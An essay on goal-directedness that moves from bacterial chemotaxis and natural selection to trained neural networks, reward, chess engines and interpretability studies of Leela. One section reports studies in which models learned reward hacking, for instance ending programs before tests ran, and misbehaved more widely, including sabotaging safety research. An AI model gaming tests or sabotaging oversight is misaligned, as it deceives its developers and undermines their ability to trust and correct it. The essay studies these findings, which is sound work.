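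But the gradient alone can't explain the bacterium's direction. A gradient of glycerol has no effect on *E. coli*, and the mutants that Berg and Brown called nonchemotactic swim well but don't follow any gradient. So the receptors and the machinery behind them determine which chemicals act as a field. McShea could accept this and say that direction requires both a field and something able to respond to it. But then it is harder to see why a ball in a valley isn't goal-directed, since gravity acts on it everywhere and brings it back from every side. He would probably answer that the ball has too little freedom, because he thinks goal-directed things need a balance between direction from the field and room to wander.

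McShea extends the idea to people, though he says he is speculating. He suggests that a want is a large, slow brain state that surrounds and directs thought, so a person going to the post office can take a phone call, find a road closed, and still get there. Unlike the bacterium's field, however, this state is inside the body, and a state that lasts while the person is distracted sounds much like what other philosophers would call an inner representation.

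### Is there one thing to explain?

Okasha suspects that these accounts disagree because there is no single thing for them to describe. Mayr and Nagel both assumed that goal-directed processes are a natural kind, a group that belongs together in nature, as samples of gold do, and not just in our classification. Studying one member of a natural kind tends to teach us about the others. But learning how a salamander regrows a leg teaches us nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream.

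Biologists don't seem to need the term "goal-directed" either. Okasha searched a large database for articles published up to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords. He found 14,105, of which only 198 were in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology journals accounted for the largest share. He grants that the count doesn't show the phenomenon is unreal, since biologists can describe goals in other words. But the count does make it odd to treat goal-directedness as one of biology's basic facts, and it adds to his suspicion that we project goals onto these processes.

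He thinks that definitions based on behaviour have failed for good. They wrongly include the marble in the bowl, they can't identify one goal among the many that fit the behaviour, and they don't work when the goal is missing, as when a salmon's stream has dried up. In his view, the idea could be rescued by requiring an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour.

The bacterium is an awkward case for this rescue. The methyl groups on its receptors can reasonably be said to represent how much aspartate there was a few seconds ago, but that is more like a belief than a desire. No known part of the mechanism represents the place the cell is heading for or the concentration it would find there, and Endres's model works without either. If goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal, then *E. coli* isn't goal-directed, though Mayr used a bacterium as an example.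 Okasha allows for this kind of result. He says that if the shared feature turns out to pick out the wrong processes, we should conclude that the traditional list was never a natural kind.

### Does the cell know anything?

Other writers credit the cell with more. Okasha mentions the biologist Dennis Bray, who said in 2009 that single cells have knowledge of their surroundings, and Anthony Trewavas, who says that plants are literally intelligent. As Okasha reports it, they reason that anything that learns or adapts its behaviour to circumstances has at least a rudimentary form of cognition. Okasha doesn't dismiss this, but he doubts that the states involved are mental representations.

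John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology, was much less patient with a similar claim in *Do bacteria think?* (Evolving Thoughts, 2007). He was replying to Pamela Lyon, who argues that cognition is as basic to life as breathing, and to the bacteriologist James Shapiro. Wilkins imagines somebody calling what some ants do "ant baseball" because it resembles baseball. The name does no harm until somebody else uses the rules of baseball to predict what the ants will do next. He asked Shapiro what we would lose if we stopped using words like "knowledge", "information" and "problem" for bacteria, and thought we would lose nothing.

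The word "information", at least, now seems scientifically useful in describing how a bacterium swims towards food. Mattingly and colleagues (*Nature Physics*, 2026) use it in a strict mathematical sense, for how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This measure sets an upper limit on how fast a cell can climb a chemical gradient, and without it nobody could have found that 99 per cent of the information available from the molecules goes unused. They also write that the cell's task is to infer how the concentration is changing. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) likewise describes cells as taking in information to get as much of the attractant as possible. Such descriptions can guide research by helping scientists decide what to measure.

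Carrying information about its surroundings doesn't establish that the cell knows anything in Bray's sense, because the bent metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the room in the same mathematical sense. If "knowledge" is to mean more than this, Bray's side needs to show that the cell adapts or learns. *E. coli* does adapt, since its tumbling depends on what happened over the last four seconds. Learning would require the rule for when it tumbles to change with what happens to the cell. One way to test for learning would be to let ordinary cells swim repeatedly up a gradient to an attractant that always harmed them, and see whether the cells themselves stopped going, or only their descendants after many generations of selection.

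## Natural selection and other blind optimizers

Natural selection produced the bacterium's attraction to galactose, and people often say that selection wants things too. Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that in popular culture, mother nature "chooses" the best traits and "discards" the worst.

A common claim is that evolution wants offspring. The thing that wants them could be the process of selection, which would have to drive a population towards having more young; a gene, which would have to end up in more and more bodies; or an animal, which would have to do whatever leaves it the most descendants. People switch between these three without noticing, although a gene can spread through a population while the population has fewer and fewer young.

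Natural selection happens whenever organisms differ in ways that affect how many offspring they have and that their offspring inherit. A trait becomes more common if the organisms that have it produce more offspring than average in this generation. People call selection blind because a trait's effect on the population fifty generations from now has no influence on whether it spreads today.

### How selection can leave everyone worse off

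Imagine a large population of creatures that reproduce without mating and behave exactly as their parent did. Each meets one other at random, and the meeting determines how many young it has. Two cooperators have three each. A defector that meets a cooperator has five, and the cooperator has none. Two defectors have one each. (Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.)

If a share x of the population defects, the average numbers of young are

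cooperator: 3(1 − x)

defector: 5(1 − x) + x = 5 − 4x

With 1 per cent defectors, a cooperator has 2.97 young and a defector has 4.96. The difference is 2 − x, which is positive whatever x is, so defectors always outbreed cooperators. But the average for the whole population is 3 − x − x², which falls as defectors spread:

| Generation | Defectors | Young per cooperator | Young per defector | Population average |
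| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

At the start the population could nearly triple in a generation. By the end it barely replaces itself.

So "evolution wants offspring" is false of the process on the unless-prevented reading. Let S include every mixture of the two types, and let P list droughts, new mutations and interfering breeders. Even if nothing in P happens, the average number of offspring falls towards one. On the same reading, selection does "want" everyone to defect, because it brings that about from every mixture in S. That forecast is correct, but nobody could get it from the word "offspring" without first working out the payoffs.

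The gene for defecting is a better candidate for "wanting" copies of itself, since it spreads whatever its starting share of the population. However, the gene for cooperating would triple its copies every generation if there were no defectors. If rival genes count as outside obstacles, then both genes "want" copies, and we can't predict from that alone which will spread.

### What selection does increase

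In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which seems to contradict the table. It equates the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness (here, the average number of young) with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the spread in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can't fall, but Fisher himself constructed an example in which it did.

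Price (1972), in *Fisher's ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, reconciled the two by splitting the change in mean fitness into parts. Fisher's theorem covers only the part that would occur if gene frequencies changed while the genes' average effects on fitness stayed the same.

After one generation the defectors' share rises from 1 to 1.66 per cent. If defectors still had 4.96 young and the others 2.97, this would raise the average by 0.0066 × 1.99, or about 0.013. When generations are separate, the theorem gives the increase as the variance in the number of young divided by the average. That is 0.0392 / 2.99, which is also 0.013, so the theorem holds exactly. But individuals now meet more defectors, which lowers the average by 0.020, so overall it falls by 0.007.

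Price explains that Fisher attributed this second part to a change in the environment, which he took to include the other genes in the population. Grafen, in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, likewise describes the part the theorem covers as the change due to natural selection. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, disagrees, because selection changes gene frequencies, and this changes the effects that genes have. Birch has the better case. The same births produce both the gain of 0.013 and the loss of 0.020, so it is hard to attribute only the gain to selection.

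Mean fitness rises reliably in some models. Birch lists their conditions: only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is, and the types differ only in survival. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that adding a second gene can make mean fitness fall. Sexual reproduction gives offspring new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent can do harm in a new combination.

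### The organism as an agent

Biologists who study animals in the field usually have a different subject in mind, the individual animal. They ask what it would do if it were trying to have as many descendants as possible, and then check whether it does that. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, set out to give this practice a mathematical basis. Three years later, Grafen observed that most field biologists viewed animals as acting as if they had this goal, although population genetics, as it stood, didn't support that view.

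Once every creature defects, each has one young. They would each have three if they all cooperated, but a creature that cooperated alone would have none, so each does best by defecting. An observer can predict this outcome by treating each creature as wanting its own young, but would get it wrong by treating the population as wanting young.

Grafen proved several links between selection and this kind of individual success. For instance, if every organism has the best trait available, selection has no differences in success to act on. If organisms differ in success, each gene changes in frequency according to how strongly it is associated with success. As Birch explains, the original proofs assume that there are no mutations, inheritance is fair, all organisms face the same problem, and success doesn't depend on what others do. Grafen later dropped the last assumption for social behaviour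 by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. He didn't fully solve the case where success depends on how common a trait is.

Sexual inheritance causes a further difficulty. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because one copy protects against malaria while two cause a serious anaemia. Suppose that everyone has one copy. Everyone then has the fittest combination, so selection has no differences to act on. Yet about a quarter of the next generation will have no copies and another quarter will have two. Inheritance alone moves the population away from the ideal state, and the population settles at a mixture in which some people always have the less fit combinations.

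Grafen has pointed out such cases himself, but still expects something close to fitness maximization in general. Birch thinks this goes beyond what the proofs establish. The biologist Peter Hammerstein offers a partial solution by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before the end of the line. For example, a new mutation might one day protect against malaria without causing anaemia. Whether it comes in time depends on how often mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same. Someone who says that an animal acts as if it wanted descendants therefore needs evidence about the history of the particular trait.

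### Taste buds and ice cream

Even an animal whose behaviour was perfect for its ancestors' surroundings may not be trying to leave descendants. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title comes from a distinction by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would work out what leaves the most descendants in its present situation and do that, while an adaptation-executer does what helped its ancestors reproduce.

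Yudkowsky's example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. Ice cream now contains more sugar and fat than anything those people could find, and our taste buds respond to them as strongly as ever, even though in rich countries the extra calories do harm. Nor does bread taste worse to us for lacking the vitamins once common in leaves and nuts. Yudkowsky says that anyone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

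He compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but that intention existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds didn't even have a designer. They exist because a long series of ancestors liked sugar, ate it and had children.

An animal can be described as maximizing its fitness or as acting on evolved habits. The two descriptions are compatible in the surroundings where the habits evolved. Leaving descendants explains why the animal has its habits, the habits explain how it leaves descendants, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour once the surroundings change. If people were maximizing fitness, those with plenty of calories should lose their taste for sugar and look for whatever nutrient they lack. Sales of sweets suggest that they don't. People aren't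 maximizing the fitness they would have had in the Stone Age either, since nobody eating chocolate is working out what would have helped a hunter-gatherer.

Adler's mutant bacteria, which swam to a sugar they couldn't digest, passed and failed the same tests. People, unlike these bacteria, can plan. Someone who wants chocolate can find a shop in an unfamiliar city, so "she wants chocolate" predicts a great deal about what she will do. "She wants descendants" predicts much less, and is plainly wrong about people who choose to have none.

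### When an organism pulls in two directions

Okasha uses the distinction between process and product to decide when biologists may talk about agents. According to Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Okasha thinks that treating an evolved organism as an agent is often justified, but that treating selection itself as one often leads to confusion.

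Okasha considers this way of talking a useful metaphor. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for such a want, and hormones drive her behaviour. "Wants" here refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function. Okasha thinks the metaphor adds something to talk of functions because it describes the whole animal, whereas a function belongs to one trait. Saying that the animal wants something assumes that its traits evolved because they serve one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose.

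A trait doesn't always help the organism that has it to reproduce. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm and father no sons. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring and so passes his X to about 50 daughters. If a male with the unusual X has only 60 offspring, they are all daughters and all carry it. His X is passed on more often than the ordinary male's, even though he has 40 fewer offspring. A biologist who assumed that everything in the fly serves the fly's reproduction could not explain why the Y-carrying sperm are destroyed.

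Okasha's other example is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. During the day, the ant forages normally.

Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, in people as well as in flies. We still say what a man wants when some of his desires conflict. When part of an organism works against the rest, a determined speaker can still describe what happens as something the organism does. For example, some plants carry genes in their mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing parts) that prevent the plant from producing pollen. Okasha would say that this male sterility is the genes' goal, not the plant's. Wilson replies that one could also say the plant tolerates the genes.

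One could say that the fly tolerates its X chromosome, but that description comes after the discovery and doesn't predict it. Saying that the chromosome promotes its own copies leads a biologist to look for missing sons. Gardner (2019) recommends judging the idea of an agent by whether it leads to testable hypotheses, which he considers to be what matters in science. He complains that Okasha concentrates instead on how well the idea describes organisms.

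### Selection for one trait and not another

Biologists also say that selection favours a trait *for* one of its effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), and at greater length with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), that this makes no sense for a process without a mind. Polar bears are white and match their surroundings, and where there is always snow, any bear with one of these traits has the other. A breeder who kept only the white bears could tell us whether she wanted whiteness or camouflage. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor thought that nothing else about it could settle which trait was selected for.

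One reply uses a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in 1984. A tube contains balls of several sizes and is divided by shelves, with smaller holes in each lower shelf. The smallest balls are all green. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. If somebody painted them red, they would still fall through. The holes have no mind either, but there is still a fact about which property let the balls through.

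The same reply works for the bears. A seal fails to notice a white bear because it contrasts too little with the snow, and on dark rock whiteness wouldn't help. Fodor objected that such comparisons concern things that never happened to the bears, and that selection can't respond to what never happened. Selection doesn't need to, because the lack of contrast affected actual seals, and the comparison with dark rock is only our way of finding that out.

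His objection is harder to answer where two descriptions fit the same causes. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which around a pond are mostly flies. Did selection favour snapping at flies, or at small dark moving things that are usually food? The example of the seal and the snow doesn't settle this, because every meal the frog's ancestors ate fits both descriptions. A person could want flies and refuse a pellet of the same size, but we may have to accept that selection has no aim that specific.

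### Training and the trained network

Machine learning has a blind optimizer of its own. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and then changes each weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent, the method Flint's program used to find the square root of two. If the steps are small enough and each slope is calculated from all the examples, the loss falls at every step until the weights reach a point where the slope is zero. The loss at that point may be far above the lowest possible.

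"Training wants low loss" is more accurate than "evolution wants offspring". With a fixed set of training examples, the measure of loss stays the same as the network changes, whereas in evolution a defector's success changes as other defectors spread. Even if it's right to say that training wants low loss, it doesn't follow that the trained network wants it too.

Suppose engineers train a network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network could learn to respond to the animal or to the ground. Either way, it would get every training photograph right with the same loss, so the loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward one over the other. A network that responds to the ground labels a cow on a beach "camel". Nothing in the network detects the mistake or tries to correct it, because the engineers calculated the loss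 only during training.

This resembles Fodor's problem, but the engineers can settle it by testing the network on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The answer also matters more to them than the frog's case does to a biologist, because they will use the network in places where cows walk on beaches.

### Optimizers that training might produce

The network with the cows has a habit but does not plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, examines what would happen if training produced a network that did. They use "optimizer" more narrowly than Yudkowsky or Flint, only for systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer.

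They argue that training on a varied task may favour a general search procedure, because it may be more compact than a separate rule for every situation. But training responds only to what the network does on the training examples, so it can produce any inner objective that leads to good outputs on those examples, even one that leads to bad outputs elsewhere.

*Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts simple creatures that evolved fixed rules, such as growing towards light, with animals that evolved drives, such as hunger. People evolved hunger and worked out for themselves that they could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Hunger isn't a desire for descendants, though it used to lead to them.

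The precedent shows that a blind process can produce planners whose goals differ from what the process favoured, but not how often gradient descent will do so. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that goes on learning for years, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly. Hubinger and his colleagues were describing a possibility, and researchers have to look inside a given network to find out whether it contains a search and an objective.

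### Does a trained model want reward?

In reinforcement learning, the network acts and the training program gives it a number, called the reward, for how well it did. It is natural to suppose that the network then wants reward, as a dog wants biscuits. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple form of the method,

change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action just taken more likely

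The reward is a multiplier here. The network doesn't have to receive it as an input, whereas a dog trained with biscuits tastes its reward.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever in the network led from seeing rubbish to picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its history has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. Turner sees reward as part of the history that shaped the network, much as past meals are part of the history that shaped our taste buds.

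He doesn't rule out that a network could come to want reward. If thoughts about the button had often come just before a reward, training would have strengthened them too. This could plausibly happen in language models, which are trained on text about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning begins.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model in training on programming problems learned to make the tests pass without solving the problems, for instance by ending the program before the tests could run. The plan often appeared in its written reasoning. Such a model is aiming to pass the tests, not just executing habits of good programming. Still, wanting the tests to pass is different from wanting reward. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to offer the model a choice in which passing the tests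 no longer brings reward, or in which something else does.

Two other experiments from that year suggest that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers rewarded the same thing but told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models cheated as much as before, and most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

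In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, including Turner, had a model write solutions under instructions that encouraged cheating. They threw out every solution that cheated and trained the model on the rest, with the instructions removed. Training still made the model more likely to cheat. Some of the remaining solutions came with reasoning about cheating, and training had reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

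## A chess program trying to win

A traditional chess engine is easier to examine than a trained model because programmers write its objective into the code, along with the rules of the game and a procedure for choosing moves. If someone says the engine is trying to win, we can check the claim against both its play and its code.

### How an engine picks a move

The engine lists its legal moves and the opponent's possible replies to each, then scores every resulting position. The simplest score counts pieces. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the engine subtracts the opponent's total from its own. It rates each move by the reply that would leave it with the lowest score, then plays the move with the highest rating. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

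Suppose that the two sides are level and the engine is choosing between three moves:

| Engine's move | Opponent's best reply | Score after that reply | Score after any other reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes rook | Pawn takes queen | 5 − 9 = −4 | +5 |
| Knight takes knight | Pawn takes knight | 3 − 3 = 0 | +3 |
| Pawn advances | Bishop takes pawn | −1 | 0 |

The engine exchanges knights because the worst outcome of that move is 0, compared with −4 for taking the rook and −1 for the third move. A program that expected a random reply would take the rook instead. If the opponent has 30 legal replies and only one captures the queen, taking the rook scores +4.7 on average, against +2.9 for the exchange.

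A search this short can misjudge a move because it stops too early. If the engine could capture the bishop on its next turn, the opponent would lose more than it gained by taking the pawn. The opponent would then reply differently, and advancing the pawn would be worth 0, the same as exchanging knights. So real engines apply the same rule many moves deep (counting each player's turn as one move). A position has the value of the best position the engine can move to if it is the engine's turn, or the worst one for the engine that the opponent can move to if it is the opponent's turn. The engine counts pieces only in the positions where the search stops. Checkmate scores higher than any number of pieces, so the engine will give up its queen if that forces mate.

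With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 sequences of two moves, 810,000 of four and 729 million of six. Engines avoid much of this work by using alpha-beta pruning. Once the engine has found that exchanging knights guarantees a score of 0, and that advancing the pawn allows a reply that scores −1, it can skip the other 29 replies to the pawn move, because none of them could make that move better than the exchange. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) call Stockfish 17 the strongest engine of the time and describe it as combining this kind of search with a more elaborate scoring rule that includes a neural network.

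### What "it wants to checkmate you" predicts

Someone with the code could work out the engine's next move by hand. At one position a second, 729 million positions would take 23 years. "It wants to checkmate you" gives useful forecasts at once. If you leave your king open to mate in one, the engine will play it. If you are a weak player, you will lose whichever opening you choose and however you defend, though you can't say by which moves. (If you could predict all its moves, you could play as well as it does.)

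We can also describe Dennett's lectern as "wanting" to stay where it is, but that tells us nothing we didn't already know. Knowing the chess engine's goal, however, lets a beginner predict the result of a calculation that nobody could do by hand. Knowing the code is still better for predicting the engine's mistakes. A programmer who knows that an engine looks only six moves ahead can set a trap that takes eight moves to close, but someone who knows only that the engine "wants" to checkmate them would have no reason to expect the trap to work.

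A goal description should also let us predict what happens when circumstances change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two programs for noughts and crosses in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One reads the rules and uses minimax. The other looks up each position in a table that lists the right move. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program completes its row and loses. Shah concludes that when we say something is pursuing a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in situations we haven't observed. We could say that the second program wants to play the moves in its table, which would be true under both sets of rules. Shah wants to exclude goals like that, but admits that he doesn't know how to in general.

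Stockfish falls between Shah's two programs. It can work out a good move in a position that nobody has ever reached, but its programmers built in the aim of checkmate. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Mészáros and colleagues note that Stockfish can't play this game, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version whose code covers other variants.

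### Where the want ends

A chess engine can respond to any legal move. But if its opponent overturns the board, it doesn't set the pieces up again, and if its opponent switches off the computer, it doesn't try to keep the power on.

On the unless-prevented reading, we can say that the engine still wanted to win and that the opponent prevented it. But the opponent's good moves are also outside the engine and can stop it from winning. If those count as prevention, a program that picks legal moves at random wants to win just as much, since whenever it fails, its opponent's moves prevented it. The engine differs from that program because most of what an opponent can do on the board doesn't stop it.

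A speaker therefore has to say which obstacles the program is supposed to overcome. Otherwise, the claim that it will win "unless prevented" can't be refuted, because any failure can count as prevention. An afternoon of play could refute a more specific claim, such as "this engine will checkmate any club player, whatever legal moves the player makes, as long as nobody interferes with the board, the program or the power supply."

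A person playing for prize money can deal with more kinds of obstacles than a chess engine can. If someone knocks over the pieces, she puts them back from memory or calls the arbiter, and if the lights go out, she asks for another room. She also has more ways to try to win, such as bribing her opponent. The engine's search covers only legal moves, which limits both the obstacles it can respond to and the means it can use. It never considers a line in which somebody switches it off, or one in which it stops them.

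Making the engine stronger wouldn't change this. With a thousand times more computing power it would look further ahead on the same 64 squares and would be just as easy to switch off. Skill within a range therefore tells us nothing about how wide the range is, at least in chess. (Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagree about whether the two can stay so separate in long tasks outside a game.)

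### Deep Blue and IBM

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the match to distinguish a program's goal from its makers' goals. The engineers wanted scientific fame, promotion inside IBM and progress in their field. Deep Blue, not the engineers, searched the tree of possible moves and steered the game, and it did so without trying to make anybody famous.

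The two goals led to different responses to failure. After Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996, the machine did nothing about the defeat, while the engineers improved it for a rematch the next year. If IBM had decided that a narrow loss would be better publicity, the engineers might have started hoping for one, but Deep Blue would have kept playing to win until somebody changed its code.

People around a machine can also make its range look wider than it is. If Deep Blue had crashed during a game, its operators would have restarted it, and someone watching only the board would have seen the attack pause and then resume. The operators and the machine would have produced that persistence together. To find out how much of it came from the machine, an observer would have to watch the machine play without the operators' help.

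### A loop, an engine and a robot

Programmers say that many simpler programs are "trying" to do something. For example, a loop that downloads a file requests it, checks whether all of it has arrived, and if not, waits a few seconds and requests it again. If half of all requests fail at random, ten in a row will fail only about once in a thousand times, so the loop handles a bad connection well. But if somebody has moved the file to another address, every request will fail. The loop repeats one action, whereas the chess engine chooses its moves based on what its opponent has done.

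*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes a program that does less than the loop. His imaginary robot moves forward a little at a time and sweeps its surroundings with a camera. When the blue in part of the image passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at that spot and moves on. Anyone watching would say it wants to get rid of blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires through the hologram, ignores the projector, and does the same every time it returns. Next he puts a lens over the camera that inverts the colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and it starts shooting yellow things. He argues that even if the robot had a separate module with human intelligence that understood holograms perfectly, it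 would go on firing as before, because its program doesn't use that module.

Perhaps the robot wants its camera image to be free of blue, just as the thermostat with the ice pack kept its sensor warm. The robot's behavior with the lens fits this suggestion, since shooting yellow things removes blue from the image. Its behavior with the hologram doesn't fit, because the robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue is still there. A thermostat keeps the heater on until the reading changes, and even the download loop checks its result, but the robot never checks whether its shot removed the blue.

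Alexander concludes that the robot is executing a behaviour, not minimizing anything, and that "blue-minimizing" was at most its builder's goal. A good reason to think so is that the robot's program never compares one outcome with another, whereas the chess engine's program does so millions of times before each move. Alexander's own reason is weaker, because he argues that the robot does exactly what it is programmed to do, which is also true of the chess engine.

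In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks about a robot that does make such comparisons. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and picks the action it predicts will leave the fewest blue cells. In front of the hologram it would behave just like Alexander's robot, because its prediction would be wrong every time. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at the code, or change the prediction and see whether the robot stops firing.

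### A routine called GOAL

Looking at the code can also mislead, because programmers choose the names in it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). His colleagues were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, then treating the names as evidence of what those parts did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that has come back into use in the past two years, according to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026). McDermott suggested renaming such a routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood anything. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes, in a summary with the same title as McDermott's paper, that he admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

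Suppose the robot's code begins with the line GOAL = "no blue objects", and no other line refers to it. Deleting that line would not change what the robot does. In the chess engine, the scores for giving and receiving checkmate could have any names, but if a programmer swapped the two numbers, the engine would steer towards its own defeat. Those numbers stand for an outcome and help to cause the moves that lead to it, so they can reasonably be called an inner representation of the goal.

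Programmers can heed McDermott's warning and still say "wants" to one another. "This function wants a list" means that the function will fail without one, much as "a rusty gear wants oil" means that the gear needs oil. "It's still trying to reach the server" means that the error message on the screen isn't final and that the network is the place to look. Both remarks are short and easy to check, and neither suggests that the program will work around a problem on its own.

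### Looking ahead inside a neural network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, and no programmer wrote a rule for choosing moves into its network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. Normally these outputs guide a tree search, which spends most of its time on moves that the network rates highly or that lead to promising positions. The engine then plays the move that the search explored most often. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match how often the search explored each move, so the network learns to give the search's answer without searching.

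Even without the search, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It might do this only by recognising patterns in the current position, or it might work out future moves before choosing one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated which it does in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers of processing, and each keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test which squares held information that affected the network's choice of move.

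"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 Lichess puzzles by removing those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, although no piece will land there until two moves later.

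To test this, they made a second version of each puzzle with a small alteration, such as an extra piece. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move but little effect on the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, they looked at the other squares, leaving out the first move's square and the altered square. The square with the biggest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 37.

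They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to predict the third move's square from the network's numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a network with random weights.

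The first two results matter most, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Together they are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues picked hard puzzles that Leela solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves in each puzzle, which doesn't show that Leela compares several lines, as a search must.

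*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela was likely to choose either of two good lines. Disrupting the information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start on the other, which suggests that it compares the two. Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

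Even true planning would not by itself be a goal, since a program could look ahead in order to lose. The numbers Stockfish uses to rank possible futures are publicly available, but nobody has found their equivalent in Leela's network. Cruz found, however, that the component Jenner and colleagues had identified matters more when the line ends in checkmate.

### Checkmates that the network finds and doesn't play

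Leela's network can look ahead to the right move and still choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but no longer did by the end. Selecting puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

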